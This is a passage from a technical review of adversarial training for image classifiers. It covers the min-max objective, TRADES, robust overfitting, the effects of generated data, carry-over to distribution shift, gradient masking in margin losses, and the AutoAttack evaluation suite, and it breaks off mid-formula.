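Researchers who doubt the value of explicit margin terms point out that changing the training inputs alone can make a classifier much more robust. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 without a margin term in the loss. After ordinary training, it classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 3.5% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. After training on PGD-altered images instead, the same network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under the attack. On this view, later progress came mainly from more data, larger networks and better control of overfitting, so a margin term would add little.

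### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Mądry and colleagues replace each example's loss with the highest loss an attacker can cause:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the weights and δ the attacker's change. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If the inner maximum is small enough for an example, no allowed change can make the classifier err on it. One training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

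1. Take a batch of images with their labels.
2. Start from a random point within 8/255 of each image and run seven PGD steps of size 2/255 against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
5. Discard the attacked images, because the next batch needs attacks on the new weights.

The linear classifier from the earlier sections shows how adversarial training affects the margin. With weights (3, −1) and ε = 0.3, the attack moves the input (1, 1) to (0.7, 1.3), where the score is 0.8 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.371. A gradient descent step of size 1 on the attacked input changes the weights to about (3.22, −0.60). The worst loss within ε falls to 0.206, and the margin grows from 0.5 to 0.69, although the loss has no margin term.

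### Why the gradient at the worst input works

By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the attacked input, with δ held fixed, provided the loss is smooth and the worst δ is unique. The update therefore does not need to account for how the worst δ changes with the weights. Because δ is already the attacker's best choice, readjusting it after a small change in the weights would increase the loss very little.

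When two changes to an input tie for the highest loss, a training step based on the gradient for only one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose the gradients of the loss with respect to two weights are (1, 0) for one change and (−1, 1) for the other. A step of (−0.1, 0) lowers the first loss by 0.1 but raises the second by 0.1, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step of (−0.1, −0.2) would have lowered both. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample to the claim by Mądry and colleagues that the gradient at any worst-case input gives a direction of improvement. They also proposed a method for finding better directions, which raised robustness faster early in training in a CIFAR-10 test. Standard PGD training still did better on networks with the usual components, which they say current theory cannot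 explain.

Updates for different examples can also conflict. According to *AT-Field* (2026), interactions between training examples in different batches can keep even the training loss from converging. This fits Xu and colleagues' observation that a step of adversarial training moves the decision boundary towards some vulnerable images.

### What a local maximum costs

PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, which may not be the global one. Mądry and colleagues argue that this maximum is still the worst case within some smaller region, so if it is a real adversarial example, training on it makes progress there. The rest of the allowed region may contain worse inputs that the update doesn't take into account.

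Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, put a bound on the damage for a related objective, in which the attacker pays a penalty for larger changes instead of facing a fixed limit. After H training steps, the distance from the best achievable worst-case loss is at most

C/√H + average shortfall of the attack

where C is a constant and the shortfall is the gap between the true maximum and what the attack found. If the attack reaches a loss of 0.8 on average and the true maximum is 1.1, the second term is 0.3, and longer training only shrinks the first. The proof assumes a loss that is convex in the weights, which deep networks do not have, though Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold near a local minimum.

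Training on a very weak attack can leave a network with no robustness to stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained their wide network on one-step attacks at 8/255, it classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack and 0.0% under PGD. The network had adapted to the narrow set of changes that the one-step attack produces. When they trained it on PGD instead, accuracy fell only slightly, from 50.0% against the seven-step attack used in training to 45.8% against a 20-step attack.

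### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide error under attack into natural error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lies within epsilon of the decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' network had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%, which add up to its 54.2% error under PGD.

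Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input, which keeps natural error low. In the second term, D measures how much the predicted probabilities at the attacked input x′ differ from those at x, and 1/λ sets the weight of this difference. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The attack uses PGD to maximise D instead of the loss for the true label. It starts from slightly noisy images because D has zero gradient at the clean image.

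For a small ε and two classes, the KL penalty is roughly ½ · p(1 − p) · ε² · ‖∇s(x)‖₁², where p is the predicted probability of the true class and s is the score. In this case it acts like a gradient penalty and flattens the classifier near the data. Unlike a gradient penalty, it compares the predictions at the original and attacked inputs, so it also rises when the attack crosses a decision boundary that can't be detected from the local slope.

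The linear example shows how this can enlarge a margin. All three classifiers in the table have the same boundary, 0.5 from the input (1, 1), and differ only in the size of their weights.

| Weights | Loss on clean input | KL penalty at ε = 0.3 | KL penalty at ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.1) | 0.598 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| (3, −1) | 0.127 | 0.101 | 0.500 |
| (30, −10) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 4.018 |

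Small weights keep the penalty low at either epsilon, but they make the classifier barely better than a guess, so the first term is high. Large weights make both terms nearly zero when the boundary lies beyond epsilon, but cause a heavy penalty when it does not. Both terms can therefore be very low only if the classifier is confident and the boundary is more than epsilon away. Zhang and colleagues say that the penalty pushes the boundary away from the data, so TRADES counts as margin regularisation in the broad sense, even though it never computes a distance.

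In the TRADES paper's CIFAR-10 tests, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' method on the same architecture. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.9% compared with 87.3%. The weight 1/λ controls this trade-off. On a smaller network, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

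### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that most of a nine-point gain that seemed to come from adding a smoothing term to plain adversarial training was due to when training stopped. In ordinary deep learning, accuracy on new data usually improves or holds steady as training continues. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then fell to 48.6% while the training loss under attack continued to fall, a pattern they call robust overfitting. When they continued training a publicly released ImageNet model, its robust accuracy at 4/255 dropped from 37.3% to 14.5%.

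TRADES also lost robust accuracy late in training, falling from 55.9% at its best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end in Rice and colleagues' reproduction. Its published figure came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for plain PGD training, with the same architecture and attack, it reached 57.7%, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. They chose that checkpoint by its test accuracy, which inflates the result, but the TRADES checkpoint was chosen the same way. In a separate run on a smaller network, 1,000 held-out training images were enough to find a stopping point within 0.2 points of the best.

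They also tried other remedies on the smaller network, tuning each one:

| Remedy | Robust accuracy at the end | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Weight decay (l2 penalty) | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| l1 penalty on the weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| Masking random patches of images (cutout) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Blending pairs of images (mixup) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
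| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Only the extra images clearly raised the peak. Neither of the two weight penalties prevented the decline without drastically weakening the model, which makes it harder to credit weight regularisation with much of the robustness.

Two other remedies act on the weights. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final model. With a decay of 0.995, for example, each update keeps 99.5% of the old average and adds 0.5% of the current weights, so the average covers roughly the last 200 steps and evens out their fluctuations. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes weight perturbation, which adds a second attack. After altering the images, the procedure looks for a small change to the weights that raises the loss further, then computes the update from the perturbed weights. This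 favours solutions where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little.

Weight perturbation can add little robustness when networks are already trained with extra data. *Initial Query*, a page on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, includes an older copy of the RobustBench table that lists two networks with the same architecture, both trained with extra data. The network with weight perturbation had 60.04% robust accuracy, compared with 59.53% for the other, but its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

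The theory behind weight regularisation also depends on margins. Jin and colleagues start from a bound on robust error for new data. Its main extra term grows with the norms of the weight matrices and shrinks as the logit margin γ and the square root of the number of examples increase. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the norm factor and every logit margin, so their ratio stays the same. The bound is therefore lower when the logit margin is large relative to the weights, and when there is more data. Jin and colleagues add a penalty on correlations between weights and report that it improves several adversarial training methods.

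Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the min-max formulation, in which attacker and classifier compete over a single loss, has not produced enough robustness and leads to failures such as robust overfitting. The larger gains since 2020 have nevertheless come from methods that use this formulation.

### Data and scale

A classifier that is right at every point within epsilon of each example needs a more complicated boundary than one that is right only at the examples. Mądry and colleagues argued that this takes a larger network. Their smallest networks predicted the same class for every input when trained against PGD, although ordinary training made them accurate. On CIFAR-10, making an adversarially trained network ten times wider raised its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD only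 from 43.7% to 45.8%. Rice and colleagues later found that wider networks reached a higher peak robust accuracy before overfitting set in.

Extra data have had a larger effect. The TRADES penalty does not use the true label, so it can also apply to unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version that uses an ordinarily trained classifier's predictions as the targets for these images. More recent work uses images from diffusion models, which generate new images similar to their training data.

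In the 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues measured how training on generated images affects a vision transformer, a type of network that usually needs a lot of data. They used a pool of 50 million generated images and changed only the share of generated images in training. They measured accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255.

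| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Training on generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy by about 17 percentage points. This gain is probably larger than it would be for other architectures, because transformers easily overfit small datasets. Using a larger model and training for longer added less. Under AutoAttack, the base model reached 71.31% accuracy after 2,000 epochs (passes through the data) and 72.52% after 6,000. A larger model reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000.

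By comparison, changing the weight on the TRADES penalty from 2 to 6 had little effect on robust accuracy, which stayed between 70.69% and 71.31%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. This is some of the best evidence that data matter more than the exact form of the regulariser. It is indirect, though, because Wu and colleagues never removed the penalty or added a term that measures distance to the boundary.

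### The leading results

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench in July 2026. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.6% clean accuracy. It is a very large convolutional network, a WideResNet-94-16, modified after adversarial training with MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the network's internal features around their average. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues first, probably because the paper used an earlier version of the ranking.

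Wu and colleagues' transformer comes within a third of a point of the top figure and has higher clean accuracy, at 95.76%. They supplement basic adversarial training with the TRADES loss, a training set of mostly generated images, weight averaging, softened labels, an optimiser suited to transformers and very long training. They used the last checkpoint without early stopping, so robust overfitting was evidently mild with this much data.

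ImageNet is harder, and its standard test uses a smaller epsilon of 4/255. The 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel reviewed averaged 46.7% robust accuracy and 73.1% clean accuracy, and the ten most robust averaged 77.9% clean accuracy. Large modern architectures are common near the top of the ranking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that seven of the 24 highest-ranked models in February 2025 were versions of ConvNeXt or Swin, or were built on them.

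### The costs and the replies

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ten steps plus the weight update take about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown at more than tenfold, but point to faster algorithms that they say add almost no computation to ordinary training. Rice and colleagues found that a fast one-step method also suffers from robust overfitting, and it can fail abruptly in another way. The strongest results still rely on heavy computation. Wu and colleagues' larger model trained at 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second on a large cluster of specialised chips. At that speed, 10,000 epochs take about 43 hours if an epoch is 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Only training is slower, and the finished classifier runs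 as fast as any other of its size. Margin methods that search for the boundary also need extra computation. For example, a DyART step took about twice as long as a step of adversarial training.

Robust models also have lower clean accuracy. Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the matches were approximate, and with exact matches alone the CIFAR-100 loss was 14.0 points. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model was 5.9 points below the best ordinary one.

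Zhang and colleagues argue that some loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable. In their example, the inputs lie on a line and the true class alternates at intervals of epsilon. A classifier that is always right on clean inputs is always wrong under attack, while one that gives the same answer everywhere is right half the time in both cases. The example depends on an attacker who can change an input's true class, but researchers choose epsilon for photographs so that this should not happen. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that much of the loss on CIFAR-10 comes from too little data, because adding generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy. Their best model's clean accuracy was still several points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.5%.

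The last drawback is that adversarial training depends on the chosen epsilon. Mądry and colleagues' networks were at least as accurate against attacks smaller than the one used in training, but accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply just above the training value of 0.3. Ding and colleagues also proved that training with too large an epsilon can shrink the margins of the most vulnerable examples. Proponents can reply that a security claim has to name some size of attack, and that training at that size also covers smaller ones. Margin methods require a similar choice, because users have to set the caps in MMA and DyART before training.

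## Why robustness to attack might or might not carry over to shifted data

An attack and a distribution shift, such as a change in the weather, both alter a classifier's inputs, so a method that protects against one might help with the other. Whether it does should depend on the size and direction of the change and on which input features the classifier relies on.

### Treating a shift as an attack on the whole dataset

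The most formal argument for carry-over imagines an attacker who moves the whole dataset instead of one input at a time. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, limit this attacker with the Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of turning one distribution, P, into another, Q:

W(P, Q) = min over transport plans of the average of ‖x′ − x‖²

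A transport plan moves each example in distribution P to a point in distribution Q. The average squared distance is 0.01 whether every image moves by 0.1 or one image in a hundred moves by 1. Ordinary adversarial training is stricter than a limit on this average, because no example can move by more than epsilon.

Sinha and colleagues train on a penalised version of the loss:

φ(x) = max over x′ of [ L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² ]

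The attacker can move x anywhere but pays γ for each unit of squared distance. Training on this loss gives a guarantee for shifted data:

1. Let Q be any distribution within cost ρ of the training data, so that some plan moves the examples by an average squared distance of at most ρ.
2. Because φ(x) is a maximum, the loss at each destination x′ is at most φ(x) + γ‖x′ − x‖².
3. Averaging over the examples, the loss on Q is at most the average of φ plus γρ.

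Lowering the average of φ therefore lowers a bound that holds for every distribution within ρ. The bound has an extra term for sampling error when it is stated for the distribution the training sample was drawn from.

In the linear example with weights (3, −1), the input (1, 1) has a cross-entropy loss of 0.127. With γ = 2, the attacker's best move is 0.14 in l2 distance, which raises the loss to 0.189. Subtracting the penalty of 0.037 gives φ = 0.152. If this were the only training example, the loss on any distribution within ρ of the training distribution would therefore be at most 0.152 + 2ρ.

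### What the guarantee omits

The attacker in this example stops well short of the boundary, which is 0.63 away. Sinha and colleagues need γ to be large enough that the attacker's problem is concave, with a single peak that gradient steps can find. They also need a smooth loss, which rules out networks with the usual piecewise-linear units. They say they can guarantee small to moderate robustness, and warn that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

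Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that the concavity condition defeats its own purpose. The γ it requires depends on how fast the loss gradient can change, which for a deep network is usually at least as hard to bound as its Lipschitz constant. A γ large enough to ensure the condition holds keeps the attacked examples so close to the originals that the training is almost the same as ordinary training.

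With a smaller γ, searching separately from each example can miss the worst distribution. In one two-dimensional case, two points climb to different peaks, at a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping their destinations reduces this to 28.0 and leaves the losses unchanged, so the separate searches wasted some of the attacker's budget. The proposed remedy lets each example in a batch switch to an attacked input found for another example when that gives a higher penalised loss.

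The guarantee also covers loss, which can rank classifiers differently from error. Suppose one classifier gets every input right with a logit margin of 0.001, while another gets 99% of inputs wrong by the same margin and the rest right with extreme confidence. The second has the lower cross-entropy loss, 0.687 compared with 0.693, even though it is nearly always wrong. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same reversal can happen with worst-case loss at any Wasserstein radius. It also reports pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks for which estimates of worst-case loss and worst-case error gave opposite rankings.

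Labels further restrict which shifts are covered. When the attacker may change only the inputs, Sinha and colleagues treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart. A dataset with a larger share of cats is then infinitely far from the training data, even if every picture in it resembles the training pictures.

### Why a small margin can withstand large noise

There is a more direct argument that robustness to attack carries over to random noise. Suppose a linear classifier has an l2 margin of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes each of the image's 3,072 values independently. This noise typically has a length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, which is 11 times the margin.

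The noise nevertheless almost never changes the prediction. Only movement perpendicular to the boundary affects the score, and the noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of just 0.1. The other 3,071 directions run parallel to the boundary, and they account for nearly all of the length. To cause an error, the noise must move the image five standard deviations in the harmful direction, which has probability

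Φ(−0.5/0.1) = Φ(−5) ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. An attacker puts the whole change into the harmful direction and needs a length of only 0.5.

Larger margins help when the noise is stronger. At a standard deviation of 0.25, increasing the margin from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces the error rate from 2.3% to 0.13%.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested whether deep networks behave similarly. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error they could find using PGD. Most results were close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it most, because its nearest errors were farther away than predicted from its error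 rate in noise. Adversarial training evidently increased the distance to the boundary more than it improved resistance to noise.

Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds even when the decision boundary is not linear. If half of the noisy copies of an image are more than a distance r from any error, the error rate in that noise is below Φ(−r/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With r = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, this bound is 0.13%. However, r is measured from the noisy copies, so a large margin around the clean image is not enough. Ford and colleagues give the example of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, which resisted small attacks but did no better in noise.

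### Shifts that lie outside the ball

Sceptics point out that most natural shifts are much larger than the changes allowed under the threat model. Brightening an image by 0.1 changes every pixel value by more than three times the usual epsilon of 8/255, or 0.031. Halving the contrast around mid-grey lowers a pixel from 0.9 to 0.7, a change of more than six times epsilon. Fog that blends 30% pale grey (0.9) into a dark pixel (0.1) raises its value by 0.24, nearly eight times epsilon.

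The Wasserstein guarantee does not help much either. Brightening every image by 0.1 moves each one a squared distance of 3,072 × 0.01, or 30.7. With γ = 2, the bound on the loss exceeds 61, whereas guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. A smaller γ reduces the γρ term but lets the attacker move examples much farther, which raises φ.

The brightness change has the same l2 length as the noise in the previous example, about 5.5, but it moves all the values together, so its effect depends on how the classifier combines them. For example, two linear classifiers can have weights that are all the same size, with every weight positive in the first and half of them negative in the second. Both give an image a positive score and an l-infinity margin of 0.04, so both resist every attack at 8/255. Darkening the image by 0.1 pushes it across the first classifier's boundary but leaves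 the second's score unchanged, because the changes cancel out. We therefore cannot use the margin to predict which classifier will fail.

Adversarial training may also make networks more sensitive to some of these directions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) splits image changes into low frequencies, which vary gradually across the picture, and high frequencies, which form fine detail. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency, while random noise covers all frequencies evenly. The paper tests networks on CIFAR-10 images with added noise of a fixed l2 length, restricted to either low or high frequencies. The adversarially trained network did far better on high-frequency noise, but in the lowest band its error rate was more than twice that of the ordinarily trained network.

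Adversarial training appears to make a network rely more on low-frequency information, which helps against noise and hurts in fog. But frequency is not the full explanation. Training a network on random noise that matched fog's strength at each frequency, but lacked the structure of real fog, lowered its accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74% to 46%.

### Spurious features

Correlations that held in the training data may also fail to hold in new photographs. A spurious feature, such as the water in pictures of waterbirds, tends to accompany a class but does not determine it. Core features, such as the bird's body, determine the class. Adversarial training can change how much a classifier relies on each kind of feature.

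*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) analyses whether robustness to attack carries over to shifted data in linear regression. An attack adds epsilon times the dual norm of the weights to the absolute error, a term similar to the penalty in the linear hinge-loss identity. The norm determines whether adversarial training favours spreading weight across features.

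Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature both equal the label, +1 or −1, in the training data. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give the same clean predictions, but attacks affect them differently:

| Weights (core, spurious) | Largest effect of an l1 attack | Of an l2 attack | Of an l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00ε | 1.00ε | 1.00ε |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50ε | 0.71ε | 1.00ε |

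Under l1 or l2 attacks, using the spurious feature forces the attacker to divide a limited budget. An l-infinity attacker can change both features fully at once, so spreading the weight has no benefit. Using the spurious feature does help against an l-infinity attacker if that feature is larger. If its values are +3 and −3, a weight of one third on it alone gives the same predictions and limits the attack's effect to 0.33ε. If the correlation then reverses in new data, this classifier is always wrong, and the one with weights (0.5, 0.5) always has a score of zero.

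Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half trained against l2 attacks and half against l-infinity attacks. One test pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class or from random classes. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds lowered accuracy more in nine of the ten l2 networks than in ordinary networks, but in only five of the ten l-infinity networks. In the worst l2 case, the relative drop was 18.9%, against 9.7% for an ordinary network of the same design. In a test with land and water birds on mismatched backgrounds, all the l2 networks and 60% of the l-infinity networks had a larger gap than their ordinary counterparts.

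Recent theory suggests that l-infinity adversarial training can sometimes reduce reliance on spurious features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a linear classifier with a core feature and a spurious feature, each drawn from Gaussian clusters. To keep the mathematics tractable, Wang, Pan and Wang replace adversarial training with a two-stage procedure. They train one classifier on clean data, use it to attack the data once, and train a second classifier on the attacked data. They then test the second classifier on data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the class.

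The l2 perturbations showed no consistent benefit. L-infinity perturbations improved accuracy on the shifted data when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, they helped only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one.

Suppose the core and spurious features both have cluster centres at +1 and −1, but the core feature always agrees with the label while the spurious feature agrees in 60% of examples. The spurious feature's average value in the label's direction is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, compared with 1 for the core feature. An l-infinity attack of size 0.1 halves the spurious signal to 0.1 but reduces the core signal only to 0.9, so the second classifier is more likely to rely on the core feature.

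In experiments on synthetic data, both the two-stage procedure and standard adversarial training followed the predicted pattern. Wang and colleagues did not test real images, where it is difficult to measure how clearly each feature separates the classes. The result shows that harm is not inevitable, but we cannot yet tell which image classifiers would benefit.

Enlarging margins can cause a similar problem without any attack. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a dataset in which one feature always gives the correct label. A second feature, ten times larger, agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 298 others are noise. A linear classifier that uses only the reliable feature has an l2 margin of 1 on every example, but it can make its smallest margin larger by relying on the big, unreliable feature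 and using the noise features to memorise the examples where that feature is wrong.

Ordinary training favours this large-margin solution. With 1,000 examples, it reached 100% training accuracy but less than 40% on test data where the unreliable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Puli and colleagues prove that, with fewer features than examples, a classifier with equal logit margins on all the training examples must use only the reliable feature. They therefore propose losses that discourage margins that are too large or too small. The caps in MMA and DyART stop rewarding large margins but do not penalise them.

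### What each side predicts

Both sides expect adversarial training to help with random noise, so success there can't settle the disagreement. Their predictions differ more for fog and for newly collected photographs:

| Shift | Prediction if robustness carries over | Sceptics' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Fewer errors, because the boundary is farther away | Fewer errors, because the network relies less on fine detail |
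| Fog and contrast changes | Some improvement, as with other disturbances | Little improvement or a loss, because the changes are large and low-frequency |
| New photographs collected in the same way | Higher accuracy than clean accuracy alone would predict | Accuracy in line with clean accuracy, which adversarial training usually lowers |
| New photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds | A smaller drop than for an ordinary network | A larger drop, especially after l2 training |

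*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) states that adversarial robustness has not translated into robustness to distribution shift. The last row may be an exception because, by Wang and colleagues' analysis, l-infinity training could reduce the drop if the objects are easier to tell apart than their backgrounds.

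## Whether reported robustness survives stronger attacks

A fragile model can look robust when the gradients that an attack follows vanish or point the wrong way, which is called gradient masking. Margin regularisation is particularly prone to this because a loss that rewards large gaps between logits or features can mask gradients as a side effect. Several papers on margin methods published in 2019 and 2020 reported robust accuracies that later attacks reduced, in one case to zero.

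### How a large logit gap can stop an attack

PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss. With two classes and a logit gap g in favour of the true class, this loss is log(1 + e^−g), and its gradient with respect to the input is

∇ₓL = −∇ₓg / (1 + e^g)

The attacker needs the direction of ∇ₓg, and the factor 1/(1 + e^g) changes only the gradient's length. The factor is about 0.12 at g = 2 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ at g = 20.

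Under an l-infinity threat model, PGD uses only the sign of each coordinate, so a gradient a billion times smaller produces exactly the same step. The attack fails when the computer rounds the gradient to zero, because the sign of zero is zero and the coordinate stays where it is. Neural networks often run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, and there the rounding sets in gradually:

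1. If p is the true class's probability, the software computes the gradient as (p − 1) times the gradient of the true class's logit, plus (1 − p) times the gradient of the other logit.
2. At g = 20, p is 0.999999998, which single precision rounds to 1. The true class's term disappears, and the attack follows the other logit alone.
3. At a gap of roughly 100, the other class's probability is also too small for single precision. Both terms are now zero, and the attack has no direction.

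Multiplying the weights (3, −1) from the earlier example by 100 raises the gap at the input (1, 1) from 2 to 200 but leaves the margin at 0.5. With the original weights and ε = 0.6, PGD starting from that input crosses the boundary. With the scaled weights, PGD never moves from the input, so the test wrongly counts the input as robust.

### Three margin losses and their reported results

Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, proposed a loss that measures distances to points on the actual decision boundary. A level set is the set of inputs where a function takes a given value, and the boundary is the level set where the logit margin F is zero. Training searches for a boundary point p near each example and then writes the point's position as a function of the weights θ:

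p(θ) = p − F(p; θ) · ∇F(p) / ‖∇F(p)‖²

∇F(p) is the gradient with respect to the input, computed before the weights change. In the earlier MMA example, a weight update raised F at the boundary point (0.5, 1.5) from 0 to 0.25. The formula moves the point by −0.25 × (3, −1)/10 to (0.425, 1.525), which lies on the new boundary and is farther from (1, 1). The loss pushes boundary points away from correctly classified examples until they reach a target distance, and pulls the boundary towards misclassified ones.

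Atzmon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 81.3% on clean images and 79.74% under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031 (just below 8/255), a drop of only about 1.6 points. TRADES reached 53.49% under the same attack with the same architecture. While revising the paper, they also tested a version of PGD that lowers the logit margin directly. Their model's accuracy fell to 43.17%, below the 51.22% of the same TRADES model. They attribute the weakness to large gradients at the decision boundary, which would make the logit gap grow quickly a short distance from it. On a smaller network, accuracy was almost the same under the two attacks (38.45% and 38.54%), so this loss does not always cause gradient masking.

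Two other methods separate the classes in feature space, meaning in the values that a network computes in its inner layers. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, give each class a trainable centre. Their loss pulls an image's features f towards the centre w of its own class y, and pushes them away from the other centres:

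‖f − w_y‖ − average over j ≠ y of (‖f − w_j‖ + ‖w_y − w_j‖)

The last distance in the loss also pushes the class centres apart. Mustafa and colleagues add this loss to cross-entropy at several depths of the network. They reason that an attacker cannot make the network confuse two classes if small input changes cannot make their features overlap. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, they report 27.2% accuracy under PGD without adversarial training and 46.7% with it.

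In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) fix the class centres before training. The centres all have the same length (10 in the experiments), and the angles between them are as wide as possible. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is half the squared distance between an image's features and its class centre, and the classifier chooses the class with the nearest centre. They argue that cross-entropy spreads features thinly, while their loss packs each class densely and so gives the network more examples to learn from in each region.

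Without adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 model had 92.7% clean accuracy and 24.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack to 55.0%, compared with 53.9% for adversarial training with cross-entropy. A deeper network without adversarial training reached 31.4% under attack.

A network can amplify a small change in the input into a large change in the features, so features can be far apart even when the margin is small. Wu and Yu's layer penalty limits this amplification, but neither of these losses does so directly.

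### The four attacks in AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a test designed so that its result would not depend on how well someone had tuned the attack. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if none of them causes a misclassification.

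Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its step size as it runs, because a fixed step may be too long to settle on a peak of the loss or too short to explore. It starts with steps of 2ε and adds momentum, which carries part of each movement into the next. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last check and the highest loss has not improved since. After each halving, it continues from the best point so far.

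One of the four attacks, APGD with the cross-entropy loss, corrects for a badly chosen step size but can still fail when the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein keep this loss partly because it works best against classifiers with a random component. The attack lowers confidence in the true class as far as possible, so the error is more likely to persist when the random component changes.

Another attack combines APGD with a new loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

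DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

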